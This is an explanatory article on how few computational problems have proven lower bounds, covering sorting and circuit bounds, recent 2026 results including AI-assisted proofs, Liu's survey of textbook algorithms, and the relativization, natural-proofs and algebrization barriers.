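# How few computational problems have proven lower bounds, and how much room that leaves for better algorithms

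## What upper and lower bounds say, and why the gap between them matters

Computational complexity theory studies how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. An upper bound is a running time that some known algorithm achieves, so one can prove it by presenting an algorithm and counting its steps. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind, including those nobody has thought of yet, needs at least a certain amount of time. If the two bounds meet, we know how much time the problem requires, but they seldom do. For most problems of practical importance, the only proven lower bound is the time it takes to read the input, so nobody can tell whether today's algorithms are nearly the best possible or thousands of times too slow.

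### Problems, algorithms and running time

A computational problem is an infinite set of questions of the same form, each with a right answer. For example, deciding whether a whole number is prime is a problem, and "Is 91 a prime number?" is one instance of it. An algorithm for a problem is a finite list of instructions that produces the right answer for every instance.

Large inputs take longer than small ones, so theorists treat running time as a function of input size, n, and count the steps on the worst input of each size. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, an essay against thinking only about very large inputs, goes back to a 1965 paper by Jack Edmonds on pairing off as many linked points of a network as possible. Listing every possible pairing would solve the problem, but the number of pairings grows exponentially with the size of the network. Edmonds found a method that avoided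 this growth, which he called "good", and claimed a bound of order n⁴ steps for every network of n points. Even then he had misgivings, because nobody could say how good, in this sense, the simplex method was, though it was already a standard tool for planning and optimization. Worst-case analysis can mislead about everyday software too. Gwern notes in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the sorting method Quicksort takes on the order of n² steps on its worst inputs, yet is usually faster than merge sort, whose worst case is far better.

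The exact number of steps an algorithm takes depends on the machine and on how the programmer encodes the input. Aaronson (2017) explains in the survey *P ?= NP* that this is why theorists keep only the part of the running time that doesn't depend on hardware. They usually write upper bounds with the symbol O and lower bounds with Ω. A running time T(n) is O(g(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. It is Ω(g(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≥ c·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. A method that takes 3n² + 50n steps is therefore both O(n²) and Ω(n²). Proving that a problem takes O(n²) time requires only one algorithm that is fast enough on every input, while proving that it takes Ω(n²) time requires showing that each of infinitely many possible algorithms is slow on some input.

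An upper bound is thus a record that may not last. Bill Gasarch's post *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, lists the records for multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The schoolbook method takes on the order of n³ operations. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.807 in 1969, and later researchers had lowered it to 2.371177 by August 2026, a record that stood for about two months.

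### The lower bound that comes free

A linear lower bound, meaning one proportional to the size of the input, is often easy to prove. Suppose an algorithm for finding the largest of n numbers stops with one of them unread. If that number were raised above all the others, the algorithm would still return the same answer, which would now be wrong. A correct algorithm therefore has to read all n numbers, which takes at least n steps. The same argument works for any problem in which every part of the input can change the answer. It fails when the input comes with a guarantee, such as alphabetical order, which makes it possible to find a name in a list of a million with about twenty lookups. The size of the input is not always n. Two n-by-n matrices hold 2n² numbers, so the argument gives a lower bound of order n² for multiplying them.

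Occasionally an algorithm matches this lower bound. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. The best method for finding one without randomness had long taken very slightly more than linear time. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song achieved linear time in November 2026, with an algorithm whose main ideas came from an AI model. The running time can now be improved only by a constant factor.

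For most problems, the best known algorithm takes well over linear time, but the argument that an algorithm must read its whole input proves only a linear lower bound. A superlinear lower bound, one that grows faster than the size of the input, would show that an algorithm must do substantial work on the data after reading it. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Lipton (2010) remarked in *Galactic Algorithms* that even a proof that satisfiability requires n^(1 + 1/2^100) steps would make its finder famous. On any input that a computer could hold, that bound is indistinguishable from n.

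Numbers make it easiest to see what the missing proofs leave open. We assume a computer that performs a billion steps a second, ignore constant factors, and use base-2 logarithms.

| Steps needed | Time for n = 1 million | Time for n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| n² | about 17 minutes | about 32 years |
| n log n | 0.02 seconds | 30 seconds |
| n | 0.001 seconds | 1 second |

Suppose that the best algorithm in use takes n² steps and that the only proven lower bound is n. The headroom is the ratio between the number of steps the best algorithm in use takes and the fewest steps possible. Nobody knows the fewest possible here, so the lower bound gives only the maximum headroom, which is a factor of one million when n is one million. The true headroom could be as low as 1, in which case the current running time is unavoidable and further research on lowering the exponent is wasted. A proof that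 the problem needs n log n steps would cut the maximum to about 50,000. A new algorithm that ran in n log n steps would achieve that 50,000-fold speedup and leave at most a factor of 20 still to find. The uncertainty grows with the input, and when n is one billion, the headroom could be anywhere from 1 to one billion.

### What counts as a step

These figures are meaningful only within a model of computation, which is a set of rules for what counts as one step.

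A Turing machine, which Alan Turing proposed in 1936, has a tape divided into squares and a control unit that moves along it one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. A random-access machine is closer to a real computer because its memory consists of numbered cells, and it can fetch the contents of any cell in one step. The choice of machine affects exact running times. A random-access machine can check in linear time whether a string of length n reads the same backwards, but a Turing machine with a single tape has to move back and forth between the two ends, which takes on the order of n² steps. The choice hardly matters for coarser distinctions. Aaronson's survey explains that the standard models can simulate one another with at most polynomial overhead, so a computation that takes T steps on one takes at most some fixed power of T steps on another. Quantum computers are probably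 the exception.

Other models are deliberately more limited than a real computer, which makes lower bounds easier to prove. In a comparison tree, an algorithm can only compare two items to see which is larger, and only these comparisons are counted. Sorting n items in this model takes Ω(n log n) comparisons, which merge sort matches. The bound doesn't apply to radix sort, which sorts whole numbers in roughly linear time by looking at their digits instead of comparing them.

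A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that operates on bits, with a separate network for each input length. Its size is the number of gates. A Turing machine program that runs for T steps can be converted into a circuit with not many more than T gates, so a strong lower bound for Boolean circuits would also apply to ordinary programs. An arithmetic circuit has gates that add, subtract, multiply and, in some versions, divide numbers, but it has no access to their digits. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), warns that such circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so a limit on them need not limit real computers.

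For matrix multiplication, the gap between the bounds depends on the model of computation. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that an arithmetic circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which matches the exponent of an algorithm it had published in October. But no such bound has been proved for Boolean circuits, as Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). No proof rules out a method that uses the binary digits of the entries and comes close to the trivial lower bound of n². Gasarch thinks informed people would doubt that such a method exists, and would also doubt that anyone will soon prove it doesn't.

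A superlinear lower bound can also leave most of the gap open. The permanent of a matrix has the same formula as the determinant, except that every minus sign becomes a plus. Anthropic proved in November 2026 that arithmetic circuits for the permanent need size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial, but the best known method takes about 2^n operations. If the hidden constant is one and n is 1,000, the lower bound is about 3 million operations for a matrix with a million entries, while the upper bound is a number with 302 digits.

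### P, NP and reductions

P, for "polynomial time", is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in at most n^k steps on inputs of length n, for a fixed k. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, for example, the input is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. With m variables there are 2^m possible assignments, but a computer can quickly check whether a given one works, so 3-SAT is in NP. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and it was still open at the end of November 2026.

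A reduction turns each instance of problem A into an instance of problem B with the same answer. If the conversion is fast, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast one for A, and a lower bound for A gives one for B. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that such problems exist, including 3-SAT, and researchers soon identified hundreds more. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

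Reductions also link problems that are already in P, provided the translation takes only linear time. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given integers add up to zero, and a well-known algorithm solves it in O(n²) time. Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), counts some 15 to 20 problems tied to 3SUM by reductions in both directions, so either all of them have algorithms with an exponent below 2 or none does. When he drafted that account around 2024, the common belief was that none did, but this turned out to be wrong in October 2026.

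The P versus NP question doesn't address most of the room for better algorithms. Theorists define "efficient" as polynomial time partly so that an efficient program that calls another efficient program still counts as efficient. Aaronson's survey observes that they also found linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms for most problems in P that people care about. But a proof that P ≠ NP would not rule out an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes 1.0000001^n steps, which is only about 1.1 when n is a million. It would also leave open whether a problem in P needs n³ steps or n.

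### Galactic algorithms

O notation ignores constant factors and small inputs, and sometimes these are all that matter. Lipton, using a name suggested by Ken Regan, calls an algorithm galactic if it performs very well as inputs grow but nobody uses it, because it beats its rivals only on inputs too large ever to occur. His examples include the methods that follow from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's theory of graphs. Their constants are so large that David Johnson, an authority on practical algorithms, said he would rather run an algorithm that takes n^70 steps.

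The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that 3-SAT requires time exponential in the number of variables, n. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, as did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) is a quantity that grows more slowly than n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm offers no improvement on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, because it tries all the possibilities. That threshold is a number with more than 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the universe. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the technique inside today's practical solvers.

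Recht regards the design of such algorithms as a bad habit. Lipton defends them because they sometimes contain ideas that later work in practice, and because they can show that a conjectured lower bound is false, as happened here. The label is also not always easy to apply. Lipton put Strassen's matrix method on his list, and the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher objected in the comments that his students' versions beat the schoolbook method on matrices a few hundred wide. Others replied that a carefully tuned schoolbook method stays faster until the matrices are over a thousand wide. An algorithm with a better exponent is therefore not always faster in practice, and the exponents don't show how much room for improvement remains at the sizes people use.

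### The dispute over superintelligence

Some writers argue that computational complexity limits what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do. Gwern's essay quotes Ramez Naam, who holds that designing better minds is probably a problem whose difficulty grows faster than linearly, and Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, who points to mathematical problems that will always be hard for computers. Gwern replies that the theorems mostly concern exact answers to worst-case inputs, and that some depend on conjectures that may be false. A simpler objection is that for most useful problems, nobody has proved a limit close to the performance of present methods. Fortnow acknowledged in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers in his field lacked the tools to prove strong lower bounds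 outright and relied on assumptions of hardness instead. One of the assumptions he named, the strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026.

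## Which problems have proven lower bounds

Researchers have proved many lower bounds without unproven assumptions, but nearly all apply to models of computation weaker than a real computer, or to problems much harder than the ones people need to solve every day. The most familiar lower bound is for sorting.

### Sorting, and other ways of counting questions

A list of n different items can arrive in n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, and a sorting algorithm has to rearrange each of them differently. In a comparison tree, each comparison has two possible outcomes, so an algorithm that makes at most k comparisons can tell at most 2^k cases apart. If 2^k were smaller than n!, two different orders would produce identical outcomes, and the algorithm would rearrange both the same way and get one of them wrong. So k must be at least log₂(n!). Half of the factors in n! are at least n/2, so log₂(n!)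 is at least (n/2)·log₂(n/2), which is Ω(n log n).

Eight items can be in any of 40,320 orders. Fifteen comparisons can distinguish at most 32,768 cases, so every method that sorts by comparing items needs at least 16 comparisons on some order. Merge sort needs up to 17, and a method called merge insertion never needs more than 16.

The bound doesn't apply to radix sort, which uses digits instead of comparisons. To sort 42, 17, 12 and 47, it first groups them by last digit, giving 42, 12, 17, 47. It then groups that list by first digit, keeping the existing order within each group, which gives 12, 17, 42, 47. Sorting a million six-digit numbers this way takes six passes, or six million placements, whereas any comparison method needs about 18.5 million comparisons for its worst input order. Reading a digit has ten possible outcomes instead of a comparison's two, and the computer uses the digit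 directly as an address.

Nobody knows exactly which operations would let an algorithm beat the bound. Regan's mid-1990s survey, *On Superlinear Lower Bounds in Complexity Theory*, notes that the bound still holds if the algorithm can also add, subtract and multiply the items. Nobody has proved it for algorithms that can divide the items or manipulate their bits. A Turing machine might even sort numbers in time proportional to the total number of bits in the list.

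Element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different, also requires Ω(n log n) comparisons. Suppose that, on a list without repeats, an algorithm never compares two items that would be neighbours in sorted order. Making those two items equal would not change the result of any comparison it made, so it would still answer "all different", which would be wrong. A correct algorithm must therefore compare every pair of neighbours, and those comparisons determine the whole order, so the sorting bound applies. Sorting the list and then comparing neighbours achieves this bound. But a random-access machine can solve the problem in linear time on average by using each item to calculate a memory address and checking whether an equal item is already there.

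How many questions it takes to divide a cake so that nobody prefers another person's share was a long-standing open problem until November 2026. A protocol may ask a person how much a piece is worth to them, or where they would cut to get a piece of a given value, and only these questions count. According to Gasarch (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, the first protocol with a fixed limit on the number of questions for n people dates from 2016, and its limit was a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below. Eleven researchers using OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra have now found a protocol that asks O(n³) questions, with a proof that every protocol needs Ω(n³).

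### Machines with one tape

On a single-tape Turing machine, the back-and-forth method of recognising palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions, takes on the order of n² steps, and no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof uses inputs made of n/3 arbitrary bits, then n/3 zeros, then the first n/3 bits in reverse. When the machine's head crosses a border between two squares, it carries across only the current state of its control unit, one of a fixed number. If two different palindromes of this form produced the same sequence of crossing states at the same border among the zeros, the machine would also accept the left part of one joined to the right part of the other, which is not a palindrome.

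Each of the 2^(n/3) palindromes must therefore have a different sequence, and most of these sequences must have length proportional to n. The same holds at each of the roughly n/3 borders among the zeros, so the total number of steps is at least of order n².

With a second tape, the machine can solve the problem in about 3n steps by copying the input onto that tape, then reading one copy forwards and the other backwards. Regan cites similar bounds for machines with one worktape, of about n^1.5 for transposing a matrix and n^1.25 for sorting. Those bounds also fail when the machine has a second worktape.

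### Data structures

A data structure stores information so that a program can update it and answer queries quickly. The cell-probe model, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1981, divides memory into cells of fixed size and counts only how many cells the program reads or writes. It ignores the time spent on calculation, so a lower bound in this model also applies to any ordinary computer with cells of that size.

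One problem with a proven lower bound is maintaining a list of n numbers so that a program can change any one of them and report the sum of the first k. With a plain list, a change takes one step but a sum can take n. If the program stores all the running totals instead, a sum takes one step but a change can take n. A balanced tree of partial sums performs both operations in O(log n) steps, about 20 for a million numbers. Mihai Pătraşcu and Erik Demaine proved in 2004 that, with memory cells of about log n bits, any data structure needs at least order log n steps per operation on average. For a two-dimensional counting problem, Kasper Green Larsen proved a bound of about the square of log n in 2012, up to smaller factors.

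*Data Structures Lower Bounds and Popular Conjectures (2021)* describes a connection between function inversion and Boolean circuits. Function inversion is the task of using a table prepared in advance to find an input that produces a given output. For methods that choose all their lookups at the start, a large enough improvement to the lower bound on the table's size would also give a new lower bound for Boolean circuits.

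### Problems that provably need exponential time

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. It implies that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, some yes-or-no problem has an algorithm that takes O(n³) steps but none that takes O(n²).

The proof constructs such a problem. Let D be a program that reads the text of another program, runs that program on its own text for somewhat more than n² steps, and then gives the opposite answer. With an efficient simulation, D finishes within O(n³) steps. Suppose a program Q solved the same problem as D in O(n²) steps. We can lengthen Q with useless instructions until D has time to run it to the end. When D reads the lengthened Q, it gives the opposite of Q's answer, so Q doesn't solve the same problem. The same argument with larger time limits produces problems that are solvable in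 exponential time but not in polynomial time.

D's problem is artificial, but reductions show that more natural problems are also hard. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that any exponential-time computation can be converted, in polynomial time, into a position in generalised chess, played on an n-by-n board, where White can force a win exactly when the computation answers "yes". Deciding who wins therefore takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c greater than zero. J. M. Robson proved similar results for checkers and for Go under Japanese rules. The known algorithms for generalised chess are also exponential. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, and a program can work backwards through them from the finished games. There is still a large gap between the exponents in the lower and upper bounds. The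 theorem gives no lower bound for ordinary chess, because a board of fixed size has finitely many positions and a large enough table could list the right move for each.

Whether we can prove a lower bound for a game depends partly on how long the game can last. Hex on an n × n board ends after at most n² moves, and nobody has proved that deciding the winner from a given position takes more than polynomial time.

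For an example from logic, Regan cites Samuel Buss's result on deciding whether a statement has a proof with fewer than n symbols. If the input gives n in binary, this takes on the order of 2^N steps for infinitely many input lengths N. If n is written as a row of n marks, the input is exponentially longer and the problem is only NP-complete. Regan also mentions games in P with proven lower bounds of n^k, but they closely imitate the simulation in the hierarchy theorem.

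### Regan's dividing line

Regan found almost no superlinear lower bounds for the problems people routinely give to computers, on machines that resemble computers. Richard Karp listed 21 NP-complete problems in 1972, and most experts believe that all of them need more than polynomial time. Yet when Regan wrote the survey, nobody had proved that any of them needs more than linear time on a two-tape Turing machine.

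The nearest thing to an exception was a theorem that Wolfgang Paul, Nicholas Pippenger, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter published in 1983. It shows that a Turing machine can't solve certain problems in linear time, even though their "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in linear time. Its lower bound is Ω(n·(log* n)^(1/4)), where log* n is the number of times you must take the logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For every n up to 2^65536, log* n is at most 5, so the extra factor is at most 1.5. Even this bound no longer applies if the machine's tapes are two-dimensional.

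Regan observed that superlinear lower bounds were missing for every model that both worked on bits and let distant parts of memory communicate in one step. Comparison trees don't work on bits, and a one-tape machine must move through its memory one cell at a time. An ordinary computer has both features. The cell-probe model does too, but its lower bounds depend on the data structure having to answer each query before it receives the next.

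In response, Regan studied a machine that takes longer to reach more distant memory. If reaching memory cell number a takes a steps, then turning one string of n bits into another takes Θ(n log n) steps in the worst case, meaning that the upper and lower bounds agree. The proof uses the fact that some n-bit strings have no description shorter than n bits. Each move takes more steps than the number of bits needed to write it down, so a program that finished too quickly would describe such a string in fewer than n bits.

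### General Boolean circuits

Boolean circuits also have both features, since they work on bits and a wire can connect any two gates. There are so many functions of n bits, and so few small circuits, that almost every function needs about 2^n/n gates. It is hard to prove this for a specific function that somebody might want to compute. If the output depends on all n input bits, a circuit needs at least n − 1 gates to combine them, because each gate takes two inputs. For decades the best bounds proven for specific functions were only small multiples of n.

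The records came from gate elimination, which sets an input bit to 0 or 1 and simplifies the circuit, making some gates unnecessary. If some choice always removes at least three gates, and the argument can continue until almost no inputs remain, then the circuit had at least about 3n gates. Norbert Blum reached 3n in 1984, and the next improvement, to (3 + 1/86)n, took more than thirty years. Li and Yang proved 3.1n in 2021. In 2026 Mishra and Santhanam raised the record to 3.5n, and apparently later to 4n − O(log n). *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) cites the 3.5n bound, and *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) cites the later one. The first four record figures omit lower-order terms. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) notes that one formal version of the technique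 can't prove a bound above 5n.

These records are for functions chosen because they resist simplification. Transferring them to familiar problems is hard because a reduction usually lengthens the input. If it turns t bits into a formula of n = t² bits, a lower bound of 4t gates becomes a bound of only about 4√n. Yianni and Allahyar avoided this for 3-SAT by encoding difficult tests in the names of a formula's variables. They give a weight of 7 to each parity gate, which tests whether its two inputs differ or agree, and a weight of 4 to every other gate. With small deductions for how the inputs are connected, they can always fix an input bit so that the total weight falls by at least 14, which makes the total at least 14 per bit, up to lower-order terms. A separate argument shows that the circuit has at least about one non-parity gate per bit, so raising the weight of those gates to 7 adds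 at least 3 per bit. The total is then at least 17 per bit with every gate weighing 7, so the circuit needs at least 17/7, or about 2.43, gates per bit of the formula, again up to lower-order terms. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

More restricted circuits have much stronger lower bounds. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) cites Nechiporuk's bound of nearly n² for formulas, which are circuits that use the output of each gate only once. In November 2026, AI systems also proved superlinear bounds for arithmetic circuits, including VP ≠ VNP and the bound for matrix products. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports another of these bounds, about N·√(log N) for Fourier transforms of N samples.

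The first superlinear lower bound of 2026 for general Boolean circuits came from the new 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Chukhin and colleagues explain that the algorithm implies a lower bound of Ω(n√(log n)) gates, for infinitely many input lengths, on some problem solvable in exponential time given instant answers to NP problems. Before October, nobody had proven a superlinear bound even for this very large class.

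OpenAI's paper of 24 November on matrix multiplication turned out to contain a lower bound for a problem in P, element distinctness. Faisal's *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed the bound after publication. OpenAI's Lean proof covered a different kind of network, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a computer-checked translation to Boolean circuits. For a list of 2^w words of 2w bits each, n bits in all, every Boolean circuit that solves the problem needs more than (n·w^η − 3n)/4 gates once w is large enough. The exponent η is positive, but the proof doesn't give its value.

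Circuits that sort the list and compare neighbours use O(n log n) gates, so the two bounds differ by less than a logarithmic factor. At realistic sizes, however, the new bound may be weaker than n − 1, because it exceeds n only when w^η is greater than 7. If η were one half, the list would need more than 2^49 words, and if η were a tenth, w would have to exceed 282 million.

Regan's survey lists element distinctness as one of the simplest problems on which people had tried to prove superlinear bounds. The circuit bound is an exception to the pattern Regan described, but it doesn't carry over to multitape Turing machines, because converting T steps of such a machine into a circuit can take on the order of T log T gates, which would absorb the new factor unless η is greater than 1.

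### How Liu found most textbook algorithms to be optimal

In *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, an MIT master's thesis, Liu (2021) found far less room for improvement than the scarcity of proven lower bounds might suggest. Liu compared the best upper and lower bounds for exact solutions in the worst case for 113 problems from algorithms textbooks. The bounds matched up to a constant factor for 64% of the problems, and the ratio between them grew more slowly than n for another 15%. Liu describes this second group as very close to optimal, although it would include a ratio of √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

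One of Liu's examples is choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. For matrices of 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4, starting with the first pair takes 432 multiplications of numbers and starting with the second pair takes 280. Checking every order takes exponential time. Researchers found an O(n³) algorithm in 1973 and an O(n log n) algorithm in the early 1980s, and others proved a matching lower bound in the 1990s.

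Among problems with polynomial bounds, Liu counts 50 whose best known algorithms match the lower bound, and 32 of these algorithms run in linear time. For those 32, the lower bound usually follows from the time needed to read the input. The appendix marks the lower bound as "trivial" for 65 of its roughly 110 problems.

For another 12 problems, the best known algorithm matches the proven lower bound of n log n. They include sorting and several geometric problems, such as finding the closest pair among n points. The lower bounds for these problems assume a model similar to a comparison tree. A randomised algorithm outside that model, which rounds coordinates and uses them as memory addresses, finds the closest pair in linear time on average.

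Most of the remaining matches come from 22 problems for which Liu records exponential upper and lower bounds. The appendix labels 16 of its problems NP-hard or NP-complete, and the thesis treats that as an exponential lower bound. But P ≠ NP would imply only that they need more than polynomial time. Liu's "exponential" category includes everything above polynomial, so an algorithm can count as optimal even if a vastly faster one exists. Three-colouring a network, which is on the list, has such a faster algorithm. The problem can be written as a 3-SAT formula with three variables per point, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time for such formulas as 2^O(n log log n/√(log n)) times a polynomial, which is less than exponential in the number of variables, n.

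Two of the quadratic lower bounds assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is false, so they no longer have proofs. One was for maximum flow, and an algorithm published in 2022 had already beaten it. The other was for sequence alignment, which asks for the fewest single-character edits that turn one string into another. All the lower bounds in Liu's sample from after the 2000s were conditional.

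Liu's result is therefore compatible with Regan's. Many textbook problems have linear algorithms, and finding one closes the gap without a difficult lower-bound proof. Liu acknowledges that textbook problems are also likely to be unusually well studied. For matrix multiplication, linear programming, integer factoring and graph isomorphism, the best known algorithms in 2021 took more than linear time, and the only lower bound in the thesis was the time needed to read the input.

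## Why lower bounds are hard to prove

In 1949 Claude Shannon published a short counting argument showing that almost every function of n bits needs about 2^n/n gates. The argument doesn't prove a lower bound for any particular function.

### Shannon's count

A function on n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. In a circuit with s gates, where s is at least n, each gate performs one of 16 operations on two bits, and each bit comes from one of at most 2s places (the n inputs and the other gates). That gives at most 16·(2s)² = 64s² choices per gate, and so at most (64s²)^s circuits. For n = 16 and s = 2,048, there are at most 2^57344 circuits but 2^65536 functions. Each circuit computes only one function, so at most one function in 2^8192 has a circuit of that size.

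The same count shows that almost every function needs more than 2^n/(2n) gates once n is large. Renumbering a circuit's gates doesn't change what it computes, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 2^n/n. For n = 100, almost every function needs more than 10^27 gates. The best lower bound from gate elimination for a specific function is fewer than 400 gates at the same n.

The count doesn't identify any of the hard functions. We can define one by listing all the functions on n bits in order and taking the first that no circuit of 2^n/(2n) gates computes. But this function has no known use, and the obvious way to evaluate it is to search through all circuits of that size, which takes far more than exponential time.

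For a function that people want to compute, a proof may have to rule out methods that look nothing like the problem's definition. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Trying every group of 300 would take far too long, but showing this rules out only one algorithm. A proof that P ≠ NP would also have to show that no setting of a neural network's weights solves such problems, and Fortnow remarks that nobody really knows why neural networks are so powerful.

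### Relativization

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that determines in one step whether a string belongs to some fixed set. A proof relativizes if it remains valid when all the programs in it can call the same oracle. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem relativizes. It uses a technique called diagonalization, in which a program D runs another program and reverses its answer. If the other program calls an oracle, D can call it too, and the argument doesn't depend on how the other program works.

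Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved in 1975 that no relativizing argument can settle P versus NP. They described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. A relativizing proof would have to hold with every oracle, so the first oracle rules out such a proof that P ≠ NP, and the second rules out one that P = NP.

The oracle that makes P and NP equal answers any question that a computer could settle using polynomial memory. Searching for a short proof takes little memory, because a program can try one candidate, erase it and try the next. The oracle can therefore answer every NP question at once, even one that involves the oracle itself.

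The other oracle answers queries about which strings are in a hidden set. The set has at most one string of each length, and the problem is to decide whether it has one of length n. If it does, that string is a short proof of "yes". A polynomial-time program can query only a few of the 2^n candidates. Suppose it finds nothing. If it then answers "no", we add a string of length n that it didn't query to the set, and if it answers "yes", we leave that length empty. Doing this for each program at a different length makes every program wrong.

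Diagonalization and simulation are therefore not enough by themselves. A proof has to use something about how computers work internally, such as the fact that each step changes only a few bits.

### Natural proofs

In the 1980s, researchers analyzed the internal structure of circuits to prove strong lower bounds for restricted kinds of circuits. For example, a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs more than polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates to compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), even if each gate can take any number of inputs. Setting most of the inputs at random usually reduces a small circuit of this kind to a trivial function, but parity still depends on every remaining input.

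Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed in the 1990s that nearly all the known circuit bounds had a common form, which they called a natural proof. It uses a property of functions that meets the following conditions:

- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A substantial share of all functions have it.
- Given the full table of a function's 2^n values, a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the table.

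For the parity bound, the property is roughly that no way of fixing most of the inputs makes the function constant.

In cryptography, a pseudorandom function has a small circuit with a short secret key built in, yet no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random bits. A natural property would provide such a test, because a truly random function would often have it and a pseudorandom one never would. So if there are pseudorandom functions for which breaking a k-bit key takes at least 2^(k^ε) steps, for some fixed ε above zero, then no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomial-size general circuits. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't rule out such functions, since their running time still grows faster than 2^(k^ε) for every ε below 1.

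This barrier therefore rests on assuming the same kind of hardness that researchers want to prove. It doesn't apply to diagonalization, which builds a single function that disagrees with every small circuit and doesn't need a property shared by many functions.

### Algebrization

Around 1990, researchers found a technique, called arithmetization, that gets past relativization. It replaces "x AND y" with x·y and "NOT x" with 1 − x. The resulting polynomial agrees with the original formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but it can also be evaluated at other numbers, which gives more information about the formula. Adi Shamir used arithmetization to prove that a polynomial-time checker can question an all-powerful but untrusted prover to verify the answer to any problem solvable in polynomial memory. The theorem is false with some oracles, since an oracle comes with no formula to convert.

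Combining arithmetization with diagonalization produced some circuit lower bounds whose proofs were neither relativizing nor natural, but only for very large classes of problems. Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed in 2008 that this combination cannot settle P versus NP. They let programs query a low-degree polynomial that agrees with the oracle on 0s and 1s. Known theorems based on arithmetization still hold under this change, but the answer to P versus NP still depends on the choice of oracle.

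### From faster algorithms to lower bounds

In 2010 and 2011, Ryan Williams published a method for using algorithms to prove lower bounds. Aaronson's survey discusses it under the heading "Ironic Complexity Theory". The method concerns NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time.

Checking whether a circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1 takes about 2^n evaluations if every input is tried. Williams proved that if an algorithm can decide this for polynomial-size circuits of some type, and beats 2^n by a factor larger than any polynomial in n, then some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits of that type.

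The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction. A version of the time hierarchy theorem gives a problem whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in about 2^n steps, but not much faster under any system of proofs. We can write each instance as a 3-SAT formula with roughly 2^n clauses, regular enough that a small circuit can produce clause number i when given i. If every problem in NEXP had small circuits, every such formula that can be made true would have a satisfying assignment that a small circuit describes. A checker could then take this circuit as the proof instead of an exponentially long list of values.

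The checker would then join the two circuits into one that outputs 1 whenever clause i is false. The assignment is correct if the joined circuit never outputs 1, and the faster algorithm can check this in well under 2^n steps. That is quicker than the hierarchy theorem allows, so the assumption must be wrong.

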